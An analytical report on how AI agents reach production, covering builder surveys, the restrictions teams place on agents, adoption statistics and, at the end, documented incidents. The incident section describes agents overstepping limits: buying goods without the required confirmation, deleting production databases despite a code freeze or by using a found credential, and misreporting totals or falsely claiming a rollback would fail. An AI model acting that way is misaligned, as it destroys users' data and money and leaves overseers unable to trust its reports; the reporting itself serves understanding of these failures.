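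## What builders of deployed agents report

Willison wanted companies to restrict their agents so that a deceived agent could do little damage. Many were already doing so in 2025, mostly because their agents made ordinary mistakes. The most detailed account comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey between April and November of that year.

The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the researchers kept the 86 that described a system in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so the main findings rest on much smaller numbers:

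| Finding | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs a person | 41 of 60 survey answers | 68% | 56–79% |
| People help to evaluate its output | 23 of 31 survey answers | 74% | 57–86% |
| The builder ranks core technical performance first | 11 of 29 survey answers | 38% | 23–56% |
| The team uses models without further training | 14 of 20 interviews | 70% | 48–85% |
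| The team has no formal benchmark | 15 of 20 interviews | 75% | 53–89% |
| The system follows a predefined structure | 16 of 20 interviews | 80% | 58–92% |

The intervals assume a random sample of deployed agents, which this wasn't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

According to the paper's abstract, 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the researchers had asked builders to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's output. The 74% would therefore include a team that relied mainly on automatic tests and occasionally consulted an expert. About 52% ticked evaluation by another model, and 42% ticked fixed rules.

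The 38% figure comes from builders' ranking of five categories by their importance for further development and deployment. One category, "core technical performance", covered robustness and reliability as well as scalability, speed and computing resources. Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the top development challenge. Their interviews support this conclusion, but some of the eleven builders may have been thinking mainly about speed.

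Builders also seem to use "reliability" mostly to mean correct output. None of the 20 teams applied a conventional reliability standard, such as 99.999% availability. That fits the suggestion that higher accuracy let agents spread even though their consistency had improved little in the Princeton tests.

The survey is less informative about security. Pan and colleagues call security and privacy secondary concerns, partly because "compliance and user trust" ranked fourth of the five categories. But the questionnaire listed security under a different category, together with testing and integration. Builders may still have had less to fear than Willison's travel agent. Of 29 systems, 20 retrieved confidential data but only 10 retrieved data from public sources such as the web. (Messages from customers can carry planted instructions too.)

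### An insurance approval and a software failure

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps clinicians prepare insurance approval requests and get them approved. In simplified form, the agent's fixed subtasks are to look up what the patient's insurance covers, review whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identify risks. The model has some freedom within each subtask. For example, it can decide that a risky case needs a person, but it can't skip the coverage check or set itself a new goal. The agent supports nurses instead of replacing them, so a trained person can check the result.

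Speed hardly matters in this kind of work. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times as fast as giving the task to a colleague. 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for extra checks.

Another team's agent helps engineers respond to failures in a company's software. It sends simple subtasks, such as recognising patterns, to small models and harder reasoning to a stronger one. Agents of this kind in the study typically investigate the fault, write a detailed bug report and propose a fix, and an engineer decides whether to apply it. A wrong diagnosis may waste the engineer's time during an emergency, but an agent without permission to change anything can't make the failure worse by restarting the wrong server.

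With both designs, the model's mistakes become wrong suggestions instead of wrong actions. These mistakes do less harm as long as somebody notices them, though the model is no more accurate.

### Trading independence for reliability

The interviewed teams used several restrictions of this kind, often in combination. The refund agent from earlier shows what each one prevents and what it leaves to chance:

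| Restriction | In a refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Code always runs the eligibility check before the payment | The model misreads the policy during the check |
| Read-only access | The agent recommends a refund but can't issue it | Staff act on a bad recommendation |
| Sandbox | The agent changes a copy of the database, and software tests the result | The tests miss an error |
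| Restricted interface | The payment tool accepts an order number but no amount | The agent picks the wrong order |
| Internal users first | Support staff use the agent before customers do | Customers ask for things that staff never did |
| Expert approval | A manager approves each large refund | The manager stops reading closely |

Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access, and three used sandboxes. In one sandbox, an agent moves old code to a new system and tests its changes in a copy of the company's environment. The team merges the code only after it passes automatic checks. One team wrapped the production tools in its own interface, which hides their inner workings from the agent.

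Another team tried to give its agent the same permissions as its user. This was difficult because the agent could bypass the settings when documents and tools had conflicting permissions. Leaving out a capability, such as making payments, protects much better than an unenforced rule or an access system that only partly works.

Some teams started with their own employees, who can recognise a bad answer and take over. In the survey, 52% of systems mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. But 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside companies, so internal use is often only a first stage.

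In short runs, errors have fewer steps to build up before a person can correct them. But the 68% figure reflects more than deliberate caution, because the researchers asked how many steps an agent can take before it needs input from its user. A chat agent that looks up one order, answers the customer and waits for a reply would fall into the lowest group even if nobody had restricted it.

### Better models can break a working system

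Only five of the 20 teams fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on examples from their own business. Three of the five considered this essential. Others found it too much work for the benefit, partly because a team may have to redo it when the underlying model changes.

Switching models has its own risks. Suppose an old model often paid refunds without checking eligibility, so the programmers added a stern instruction to send every doubtful case to staff. A new model that follows instructions more faithfully might send staff half of all cases. The refund desk would then have more work than before, even though nothing crashed and the new model may score higher on every public test.

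Pan and colleagues found that instructions, scaffolds and tests can come to depend on how a particular model behaves. Some teams therefore ran an old model alongside a new one. The rest of the software changes too. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a vendor survey focused on 95 respondents with live agents, describes teams that keep rebuilding their systems as new tools appear, each time losing some of what they had learned about the system's behavior.

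So a builder can have good reasons to keep using an inferior model. Better models also may not bring agents to production right away, since builders may have to test again after each improvement.

### Most work has no quick test

A programmer can run new code and see whether it passes its tests, but the insurance agent's team may discover a mistake only when an approval is late or somebody loses money. By then the agent may have handled many more cases the same way.

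Teams can build a benchmark, a set of tasks with known correct answers. One team spent months creating about 40 scenarios, then six more months expanding the set to roughly 100. Even if an agent passed all 100, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. In regulated fields such as insurance underwriting, teams lack public data to start from. A company that customises a voice agent for every client would need a separate benchmark for each.

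The 15 teams without benchmarks used methods such as user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Three teams tried to test agents with the automatic tests that software companies run on every change. They struggled because an agent can answer the same request in different ways, and ordinary software can't easily check whether an answer is acceptable.

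*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes a similar difficulty among 19 interviewees working on products built around language models, who had to judge qualities that were specific to their product and often hard to define. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a literature review, finds the same divide within software development. Agents had the strongest industrial presence in testing, operations and maintenance, where running the software gives quick feedback, but remained almost entirely academic experiments in requirements and design.

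Seven of the interviewed teams used a second model to judge the agent's answers during live use. Answers that scored above a threshold went through automatically, and the others went to an expert. People also checked a sample of the accepted answers, for example 5%. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 answers a day and 1% of them are wrong. The daily sample of 50 would contain a wrong answer about every second day, so the team would soon learn that it had a problem. But 95% of the wrong answers would reach users without a human check. Sampling helps a team estimate its failure rate but doesn't stop each failure, which is the purpose of approving every case.

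### How many of these systems were agents?

Pan and colleagues asked respondents how many systems they worked on that they would personally describe as AI agents, agentic systems or assistants. Letting respondents use their own definitions was a sensible way to recruit builders who disagree about these terms, but it produced a very mixed group.

As many as 16 of the 20 "deployed agents" in the interviews may be workflows rather than agents under Anthropic's definitions, because they followed a predefined structure. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks on the final result.

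The exact number is hard to determine because many systems are hybrids. The insurance system has a fixed outer sequence, but the model may choose its own tool calls within a subtask, so one could call it a workflow built from small agents. The limit on steps doesn't settle the matter either, although the paper cites the 68% figure as evidence of "static workflows". A fixed pipeline can run through 20 subtasks unsupervised, and an agent that chooses every step can still ask for approval after each one.

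The two explanations, unclear definitions and poor reliability, overlap here. Builders limited the model's freedom to choose its next step because they couldn't rely on its choices, but they still called the result an agent. A count of deployed agents therefore includes systems that reached production partly by becoming less agent-like. Someone who uses the word only for models that direct their own work would conclude that agents arrived later and in smaller numbers.

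### The projects that never got there

Every interviewed team had reached at least the pilot stage, so the teams can explain how they cope with an unreliable model but not why other projects failed. Abandoned projects may have restricted their agents just as often. If 80% of them also used predefined structures, those structures would not explain which projects succeeded.

The rest of the survey does little to fill this gap. Only 111 of the 306 respondents stated what stage their system had reached, so about 195 of the 220 discarded responses did not include one. "Retired or sunset" was one of the possible answers, but the researchers grouped those systems with prototypes and research projects in their wider analysis. Prototypes may run for more steps than deployed agents because teams tighten the limits as they approach production, or because modest projects are more likely to reach it.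 Researchers would have to follow the same projects over time to distinguish between these explanations.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) describes the study as a survey of over 300 teams with agents in production and concludes that reliability is the barrier holding agents back. The correct number is 86, including pilots, and all of them had already overcome at least part of that barrier. The commentary's claim that builders scale back their ambitions to make agents dependable is better supported, because the interviewed teams described doing so.

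Recruitment is another weakness. The researchers found participants through their professional networks, events, social media and an online course on agents. Four of the authors work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which may help explain why finance was among the best-represented fields. The survey and interview results also differ in places. About 61% of surveyed systems used a ready-made framework for building agents, compared with 3 of the 20 interviewed teams, so at least one group must be unrepresentative on this point.

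Pan and colleagues also give no failure rates for the deployed systems. In effect, a "reliable" system is one whose builders were satisfied enough to keep it running. Only 12 of 31 respondents had compared their agent with an alternative, and 83% of those preferred the agent. That figure seems to represent ten people, all judging systems they had helped to build.

Finally, the models are old, and the teams that named theirs mentioned Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers say their percentages are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The 68% figure in particular could be quite different now, since later models can work for much longer before they make a serious mistake.

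### What later studies add

The closest thing to a replication is *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a smaller study of software engineering based on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies. It placed each company on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven companies were at Level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle limited tasks such as code review, and one was at Level 3, where several agents divide up the work under human direction. None had reached Level 4, where agents generate complete software from a general description.

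These results are consistent with the popularity of coding agents because Level 1 includes light use of agents. An engineer who runs a coding agent from the command line could still work at a Level 1 company. The scale measures how far companies have built agents into their development process, so it is only weak evidence of how many programmers use them.

The study's most useful evidence concerns four companies whose systems worked in experiments but stayed out of production. One company in a safety-regulated field had a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, assessed their severity and drew up safety requirements, but it couldn't document the limits of the system's behaviour, which safety work requires. A participant said that you need to know "the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool" before you can use it daily. Another company used agents to review code, which reportedly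 cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, but it did not put into production a broader system that would manage the whole process.

In these cases, the companies had trouble proving that an agent was good enough. Some also couldn't give agents the information they needed. One participant called comparisons with human developers unfair because "the agents do not have all the information". Company knowledge was scattered across departments, and confidentiality rules forced some teams to use weaker models on their own computers. A better model would not fix all of these problems. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues also found that human review was the check companies trusted, but it was a bottleneck because agents could produce code faster than people could read it.

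The study covers only twelve companies recruited through professional networks, so it can't show how common these obstacles are. Still, it supports a broader version of the reliability explanation, in which companies must be able to check an agent's work as well as improve it. The four obstacles it identifies don't include confusion over what an agent is.

Another way to avoid studying only survivors is to collect failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared failures recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, with failures described in research papers. About 65.5% of the GitHub records involved problems carrying out actions, such as calling tools, running code or changing files, compared with 17.4% in the research literature. That fits the builders' habit of restricting what agents can do. But bug reports probably exaggerate the difference, because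 a failed tool call usually leaves an error message that people can report, while a bad decision may go unnoticed.

Restrictions also need to cover every way an agent can act. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined the code, settings and tests of 157 open-source agent projects rather than builders' accounts of them. The projects commonly constrained high-risk actions, but the limits did not apply consistently, so they gave only partial protection. A shop that blocks large refunds in its payment tool gains little if the agent can also run a program that sends money directly. Open-source projects may be less strict than companies with paying customers, so the systems in the interviews may not have had the same gaps.

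Human approval has limits as well. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each of the system's contributions and when the system took the lead. The second group includes systems whose users only approve proposals, so the paper classifies as high autonomy what many builders regard as close supervision.

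The collection contains only incidents that caused harm, so it can't show how many mistakes nurses and engineers caught in time. But it includes cases where people stopped supervising a system that still seemed to work well. A reviewer who finds an error in one case out of a thousand has much less reason to stay alert than one who finds an error in one out of ten. An approval step that made a mediocre agent safe to use may therefore become less effective once the agent improves.

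## Surveys of how many companies use agents

In early 2025, 5% of British businesses that used AI or planned to were using agents, according to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey for the UK's technology ministry. A year later, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) found that 53% of large American companies had deployed agents, or 88% including pilots. Agent use grew between the two surveys, but differences in the companies surveyed and the questions asked probably explain more of the gap.

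### Most projects can fail while most companies succeed

Suppose every company in an industry starts ten agent projects, each with an independent 10% chance of reaching production. About 90% of projects would fail, but the chance that all ten of a company's projects fail is only 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 65% of companies would have at least one agent in production. Reports that most agent projects fail and that most companies run agents can therefore both be true.

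Large companies look better on the second measure because they start more projects. If each project has a 10% chance of reaching production, a company that starts two has a 19% chance of getting at least one agent into production, and a company that starts 30 has a 96% chance.

The 65% figure also depends on projects succeeding independently. If a tenth of companies completed all their projects and the rest completed none, 90% of projects would still fail, but only 10% of companies would have an agent. If every company completed exactly one project, every company would have an agent. A project failure rate is therefore very weak evidence of how many companies use agents.

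Few surveys count projects. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* does, and reports that 50% of agent projects are in production for limited uses or departments and another 23% are in use across the whole enterprise. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, and its report recommends more monitoring. A count of current projects also tends to leave out projects that companies have abandoned, which would make the success rate look too high.

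### What the surveys asked

A company can experiment with agents, pilot one, run one in production, run them at scale, or earn a measurable return from them. Headline writers often call all of these "adoption".

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but only 23% were scaling them (Mitchell, 2025, *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling*). The 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defined agents as systems based on foundation models that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. This definition excludes most chatbots, but respondents still had to decide whether their own software qualified.

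Most figures on how many companies use at least one agent come from companies that sell related products or services. LangChain, which makes agent software, surveyed about 1,300 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*, and 57% had agents in production. People who answer a LangChain survey are much more likely than average to be building agents. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported that 42% of organisations had deployed "at least some agents".

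According to the AI Accelerator Institute, a March 2026 survey of 650 technology leaders found that 78% had at least one agent pilot running, but only 14% had scaled an agent to organisation-wide use. This is a much wider gap between trying agents and relying on them than the other figures show. The institute doesn't say in its article who ran the survey, so these numbers deserve less weight than the others.

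Some of the lowest figures measure trust in agents rather than use of them. In a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core processes autonomously, Fortune (2025) reported. A company could run agents in every department without trusting them that much. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives the results of a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, which asked whether companies let agents change live systems without human review, or plan to.

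| Source | Date | Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | February–May 2025 | UK government | 3,500 UK businesses with at least five staff | Using "agentic AI", including pilots | About 1% of all businesses |
| Mitchell | June–July 2025 | McKinsey | 1,993 people worldwide | "At least experimenting"; scaling | 62%; 23% |
| Fortune | July 2025 | Workato and Amazon Web Services | 603 business and technology leaders | "Fully trust" agents with core processes | 6% |
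| KPMG | Third quarter of 2025 | KPMG | US business leaders | Deployed "at least some agents" | 42% |
| LangChain | Late 2025 | LangChain | About 1,300 people, many of them builders | Agents in production | 57% |
| AI Accelerator Institute | March 2026 | Not named | 650 technology leaders | At least one pilot; organisation-wide use | 78%; 14% |
| KPMG | April–May 2026 | KPMG | 204 leaders of US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | "AI agent deployment" | 53% |
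| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels | Scaling agents in one or more functions | 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones |
| Plumb | August 2026 | VentureBeat | 140 readers and panel members | Allow some unreviewed production changes, or will within a year | 56% of those with autonomous agents |
| KPMG | Third quarter of 2026 | KPMG | US business leaders | "Building, testing, or deploying" agents | 62% |

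McKinsey's 2026 results show how much the answer can vary within one survey. Among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in some part of the business, and another 33% were piloting or experimenting with them. Across all organisations, no more than 12% were scaling agents in any one function, such as IT or human resources. As in the ten-project example, a company that scales agents in only one of eleven functions still counts as scaling them.

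Survey questions about returns vary just as much. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of companies in a global survey in early 2026 said AI was delivering meaningful business value. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) reports that only 8% in the same survey had an established return on investment. Both figures cover all AI, not just agents. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, although more organisations were scaling it.

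### What KPMG's 62% means

KPMG's 62% figure, published in September 2026, has the same problem. KPMG says in one place that 62% of executives reported "deployment of AI agents", and elsewhere on the same page that the same 62% are "building, testing, or deploying" them. A company with a half-finished prototype would count under the second wording but not the first.

The previous quarter's survey helps clarify what the number includes. The 53% consisted of 29% that were scaling agents across several functions, 18% that were coordinating multiple agents across workflows, and 6% that were "developing/implementing" multi-agent systems. A separate 35% were running pilots. So most of the 53% probably had working agents, but some of the 6% may have had none in production.

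Such figures tend to sound stronger when others report them. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) correctly described companies as "deploying or developing" agents, but the summary attached to the article said that 62% of large enterprises "now run" them. When KPMG's figure rose from 11% to 33% in 2025, HRO Today described the 33% as organisations that had deployed at least some agents, but CIO Dive reported "full-scale deployment".

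The rise from 53% to 62% is also uncertain. If KPMG again surveyed about 200 people, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in fifteen, even with perfectly random samples. The share with multi-agent systems rose from 6% to 25% in the same quarter, which is too large a change to be explained by chance. But KPMG describes that 25% both as having deployed such systems and as "developing or deploying" them, so part of the rise could come from how people understood the question.

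### What official statistics cover

Government surveys are larger and are not run to promote a product, but most do not count agents. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in any of their functions. The share that said yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

That is far below the 78% the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found in a November 2025 survey of executives. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the difference to sampling and units of analysis. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. The Atlanta survey gives more weight to firms with more employees, so its 78% is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

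Weighting seems to explain less than Allen suggests, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census survey and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. That closes only 14 points of a 60-point gap. Much of the rest may come from who agrees to answer, how they read the question and, as Allen also suggests, pressure on executives to report that they use AI.

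The wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the results even when the topic stays the same. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked companies whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, so a manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements could now say yes. After the change, reported use among manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, to more than double the old rate.

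European figures don't show how many businesses use agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI, including 18% that used large language models, but it gave no separate figure for agents. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, a Brussels Times article on data from the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, lists uses such as analysing text and creating images, but not running agents. These numbers still give a rough upper limit on agent use, because a business that uses no AI can't be using AI agents.

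DSIT did ask about agents, and found that 16% of UK businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. However, its definition included driverless vehicles and robotic process automation, an older kind of software that vendors often relabel as agents. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, reported use of agentic AI was highest in the agriculture, mining, manufacturing and energy group, at 12%, slightly above information and communication. Some of those businesses were probably thinking of machinery. Few of the people DSIT interviewed had heard the term "agentic AI", so others may have used agents without recognising the name. The 1% figure could therefore be too high or too low. It also describes early 2025, before the use of coding agents grew rapidly.

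### A fall from 75% to 56%

VentureBeat's surveys seem to show companies losing confidence in agents during the summer of 2026. In July, 75% of respondents with autonomous agents said their organisations let agents make some production changes with only automated checks, or were building systems to allow this within a year. In August, the share fell to 56%. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

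The 56% combines 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes with 24% that were working towards allowing them. The total could therefore fall because companies dropped their plans, even if none of those already allowing unreviewed changes brought back human review. The companies that allowed unreviewed changes did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Among all 140 respondents, including those without autonomous agents, the combined share was 47%.

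VentureBeat also surveyed different people each month, all of whom chose to take part. In August, 53% were final decision-makers on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%, so having more of them in August doesn't explain the drop. But July's decision-makers may have differed from August's in other ways, such as industry or experience with agents. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) put the share at about two-thirds in an earlier wave of 157 enterprises. Companies are unlikely to have become bolder and then much more cautious within a few months, and a change in who answered is a simpler explanation.

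McKinsey's comparison between years is more convincing. Tinkoff and colleagues checked the findings on job cuts using the 552 people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, and the results matched those from the whole sample. The share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% over that year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at about 22%.

In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI before release said that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. As with projects, a company that releases many features can easily have at least one failure even if each feature is unlikely to fail. A company that releases 50 features a year, each with a 2% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one. The 61% therefore shows that tests miss faults,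 without showing that agents fail often.

### How "95% fail" became a fact about agents

The most famous failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report states that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders.

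This figure is based on the share of organisations that had successfully put custom or task-specific AI tools to use. About 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had succeeded. The other 95% therefore included many organisations that had never run a pilot. Of those that had, 25% succeeded and 75% failed. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organisations having piloted one and 40% successfully using one.

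Critics objected to the small sample and to the loose definition of success, which relied on users or executives saying that a tool had markedly improved productivity or profit. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it would be two or three of them. NANDA also had a stake in the subject, because it develops infrastructure for networks of agents, and its report recommended agents that learn and remember as a solution.

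A year later, Chaney (2026) used the number as evidence against agents. In the introduction to *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones*, an interview about agents on the IEEE Computer Society's website, Chaney wrote that "nearly 95% of AI pilots fail to reach production". The article gives no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from NANDA. NANDA, however, studied generative AI tools in general, and its figure was for organisations that saw no marked benefit, not pilots that failed to reach production.

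The 95% figure is poor evidence of how many agent projects fail, even for 2025. A 75% failure rate among pilots would still support the view that companies struggled to get value from AI, but NANDA's sample is too small to establish that rate either.

### Gartner's cancellation forecast

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, which is still 13 months away. The announcement included a poll of 3,412 attendees of a Gartner webinar, but it covered how much their organisations had invested in agents, not how many projects they had cancelled. The 40% is therefore an analyst's judgement rather than an extrapolation from measured cancellations.

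Whether the forecast is correct depends on what counts as a project. If every abandoned experiment counts, the cancellation rate has probably passed 40% already, since companies run cheap experiments partly so they can drop the bad ones. The rate could be much lower if only projects with a budget and a planned launch date count. None of the surveys in the table measured cancellations under either definition.

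The growth in use since 2025 is compatible with the forecast. In the ten-project example, companies could cancel nine out of ten projects while the share of companies with a working agent rose from zero to 65%. But when use is rising, a high cancellation rate is weaker evidence that agents don't work.

Evidence is mixed on the causes Gartner named: costs, unclear value and weak risk controls. McKinsey found that by mid-2026 costs were limiting AI use in about one organisation in five, and agent use in about one in ten. But 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year. In KPMG's survey, the share of respondents who said they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% in the second quarter of 2026 to 73% in the third.

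People repeat Gartner's number more carefully than NANDA's, but they often change the reasons Gartner gave. The AI Accelerator Institute attributed almost all cancellations to "an engineering failure" rather than the model's capability. Gartner's three causes are mostly about money and management, and an unreliable model could contribute to any of them. For example, an agent whose work needs constant checking costs more, and its value is less clear.

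### The obstacles that companies name

When asked what is in their way, builders usually name unreliability, as we would expect if it were the main thing holding agents back. About a third of LangChain's respondents named quality as the biggest barrier to production, more than named any other barrier. The builders in Pan and colleagues' survey also put technical performance first.

Executives in KPMG's spring 2026 survey gave different answers. Their biggest challenge in deploying agents was data readiness and access (58%), followed by the skills needed for human oversight (43%), the complexity of agent systems (38%) and gaps in technical skills (37%). Businesses that use little AI name more basic problems. DSIT's respondents most often said that they saw no need for AI or lacked the skills for it, and those who cited ethical concerns rated them as a more significant barrier than any other.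 The ONS also found lack of expertise among the most common obstacles. Both government surveys asked about AI in general, so they provide little evidence about agents in particular.

Reliability or quality comes first in two of these five surveys, both of people who build agents. This makes sense, because a business has to try an agent before it can discover that the agent makes mistakes, and a business that sees no use for AI won't try one. Executives, who are further from the work, may also describe the same problem differently. When an agent gives a wrong answer because it couldn't find the right record, its programmer may call that a quality problem and the department head may call it a data problem.

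Some of the other answers may partly be about reliability too. A company needs people skilled in oversight because it can't trust the agent to work alone. In the same KPMG survey, the most common plan for limiting agents' risks, at 52%, was to have a person check their output without approving every step. But companies with reliable agents would still need usable data and staff who understood the system, so not all these answers are complaints about reliability.

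DSIT's longer interviews show more clearly how much reliability affected decisions, at least for AI in general. Most businesses said worries about trust had not stopped or delayed them. One exception postponed a new AI system because it wasn't reliable enough to justify the cost. Another, in transport and storage, tested cameras meant to detect people and moving objects around its trucks, found them unreliable and didn't install any more.

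Confusion over definitions hardly appears among the named obstacles, but surveys are a poor way to detect it. People who misunderstand what an agent is are more likely to say they have no use for one than to report the misunderstanding, and "no identified need" was among the most common answers DSIT received. Very few of its interviewees could explain how agentic AI worked, so some respondents may have seen no need for it because they didn't know what was available.

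## Reported failures and company accounts

Individual cases can show how an agent gets from a routine request to a deleted database, provided somebody recorded both what the agent had permission to do and what it did. Surveys can count failed projects but don't show that sequence of events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects such cases and separates actual harm from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It puts a deletion by Replit's coding agent in the first group. A crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data belongs in the second, because nobody documented any harm to a customer. The cases below all involve actual harm, which amounted to $31.43 in one of them.

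Two well-known cases from 2024 involved chatbots, not agents. New York City's chatbot for business owners told them they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline liable and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, but a company that lets an agent make payments would probably find it even harder to win with that argument.

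### Eggs for $31.43

In early 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. In his account, republished by the NZ Herald, he says he logged Operator in to grocery services without thinking about the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. It switched to Instacart and, while Fowler was away from his computer, bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the bill to $31.43, but Operator reported a total of $19.68. *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database also lists the $31.43 total.

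OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any purchase. The company told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter requirements. "Occasionally" suggests that Operator was inconsistent, usually asking but failing to this time, and that the model itself decided when to ask. Ordinary software that held every order until the user pressed a button would have stopped the purchase whatever the model did.

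### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin also accused it of fabricating reports and user data.

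The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had kept believing the agent, its false report would have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

The software does not seem to have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development should never have been able to delete production data. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

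### Two deletions in 2026

On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list, the state file, of everything it manages. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes what happened:

1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Terraform therefore treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates.
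2. He stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform files to his new machine so that the agent could compare the two. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which also listed the live platform for his online courses.
4. The agent announced that it would run Terraform's destroy command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates another way. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run.

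The command deleted the course platform, its automatic backups, and two and a half years of students' homework and projects. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The agent made a serious mistake when it swapped the files, but it had earlier advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He overruled it to save $5 to $10 a month. He also had no protection against deletion and had never fully tested his backups.

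Two months later, on 24 April, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test copy of the system, the agent had a problem with its login details and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, a kind of password for software, and found one that Crane had created for managing web domains.

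The token also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

Crane's account came about 30 hours after the deletion, when PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered all the data. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered narrower tokens, but admitted that its setup process made the broadest one the easiest to choose.

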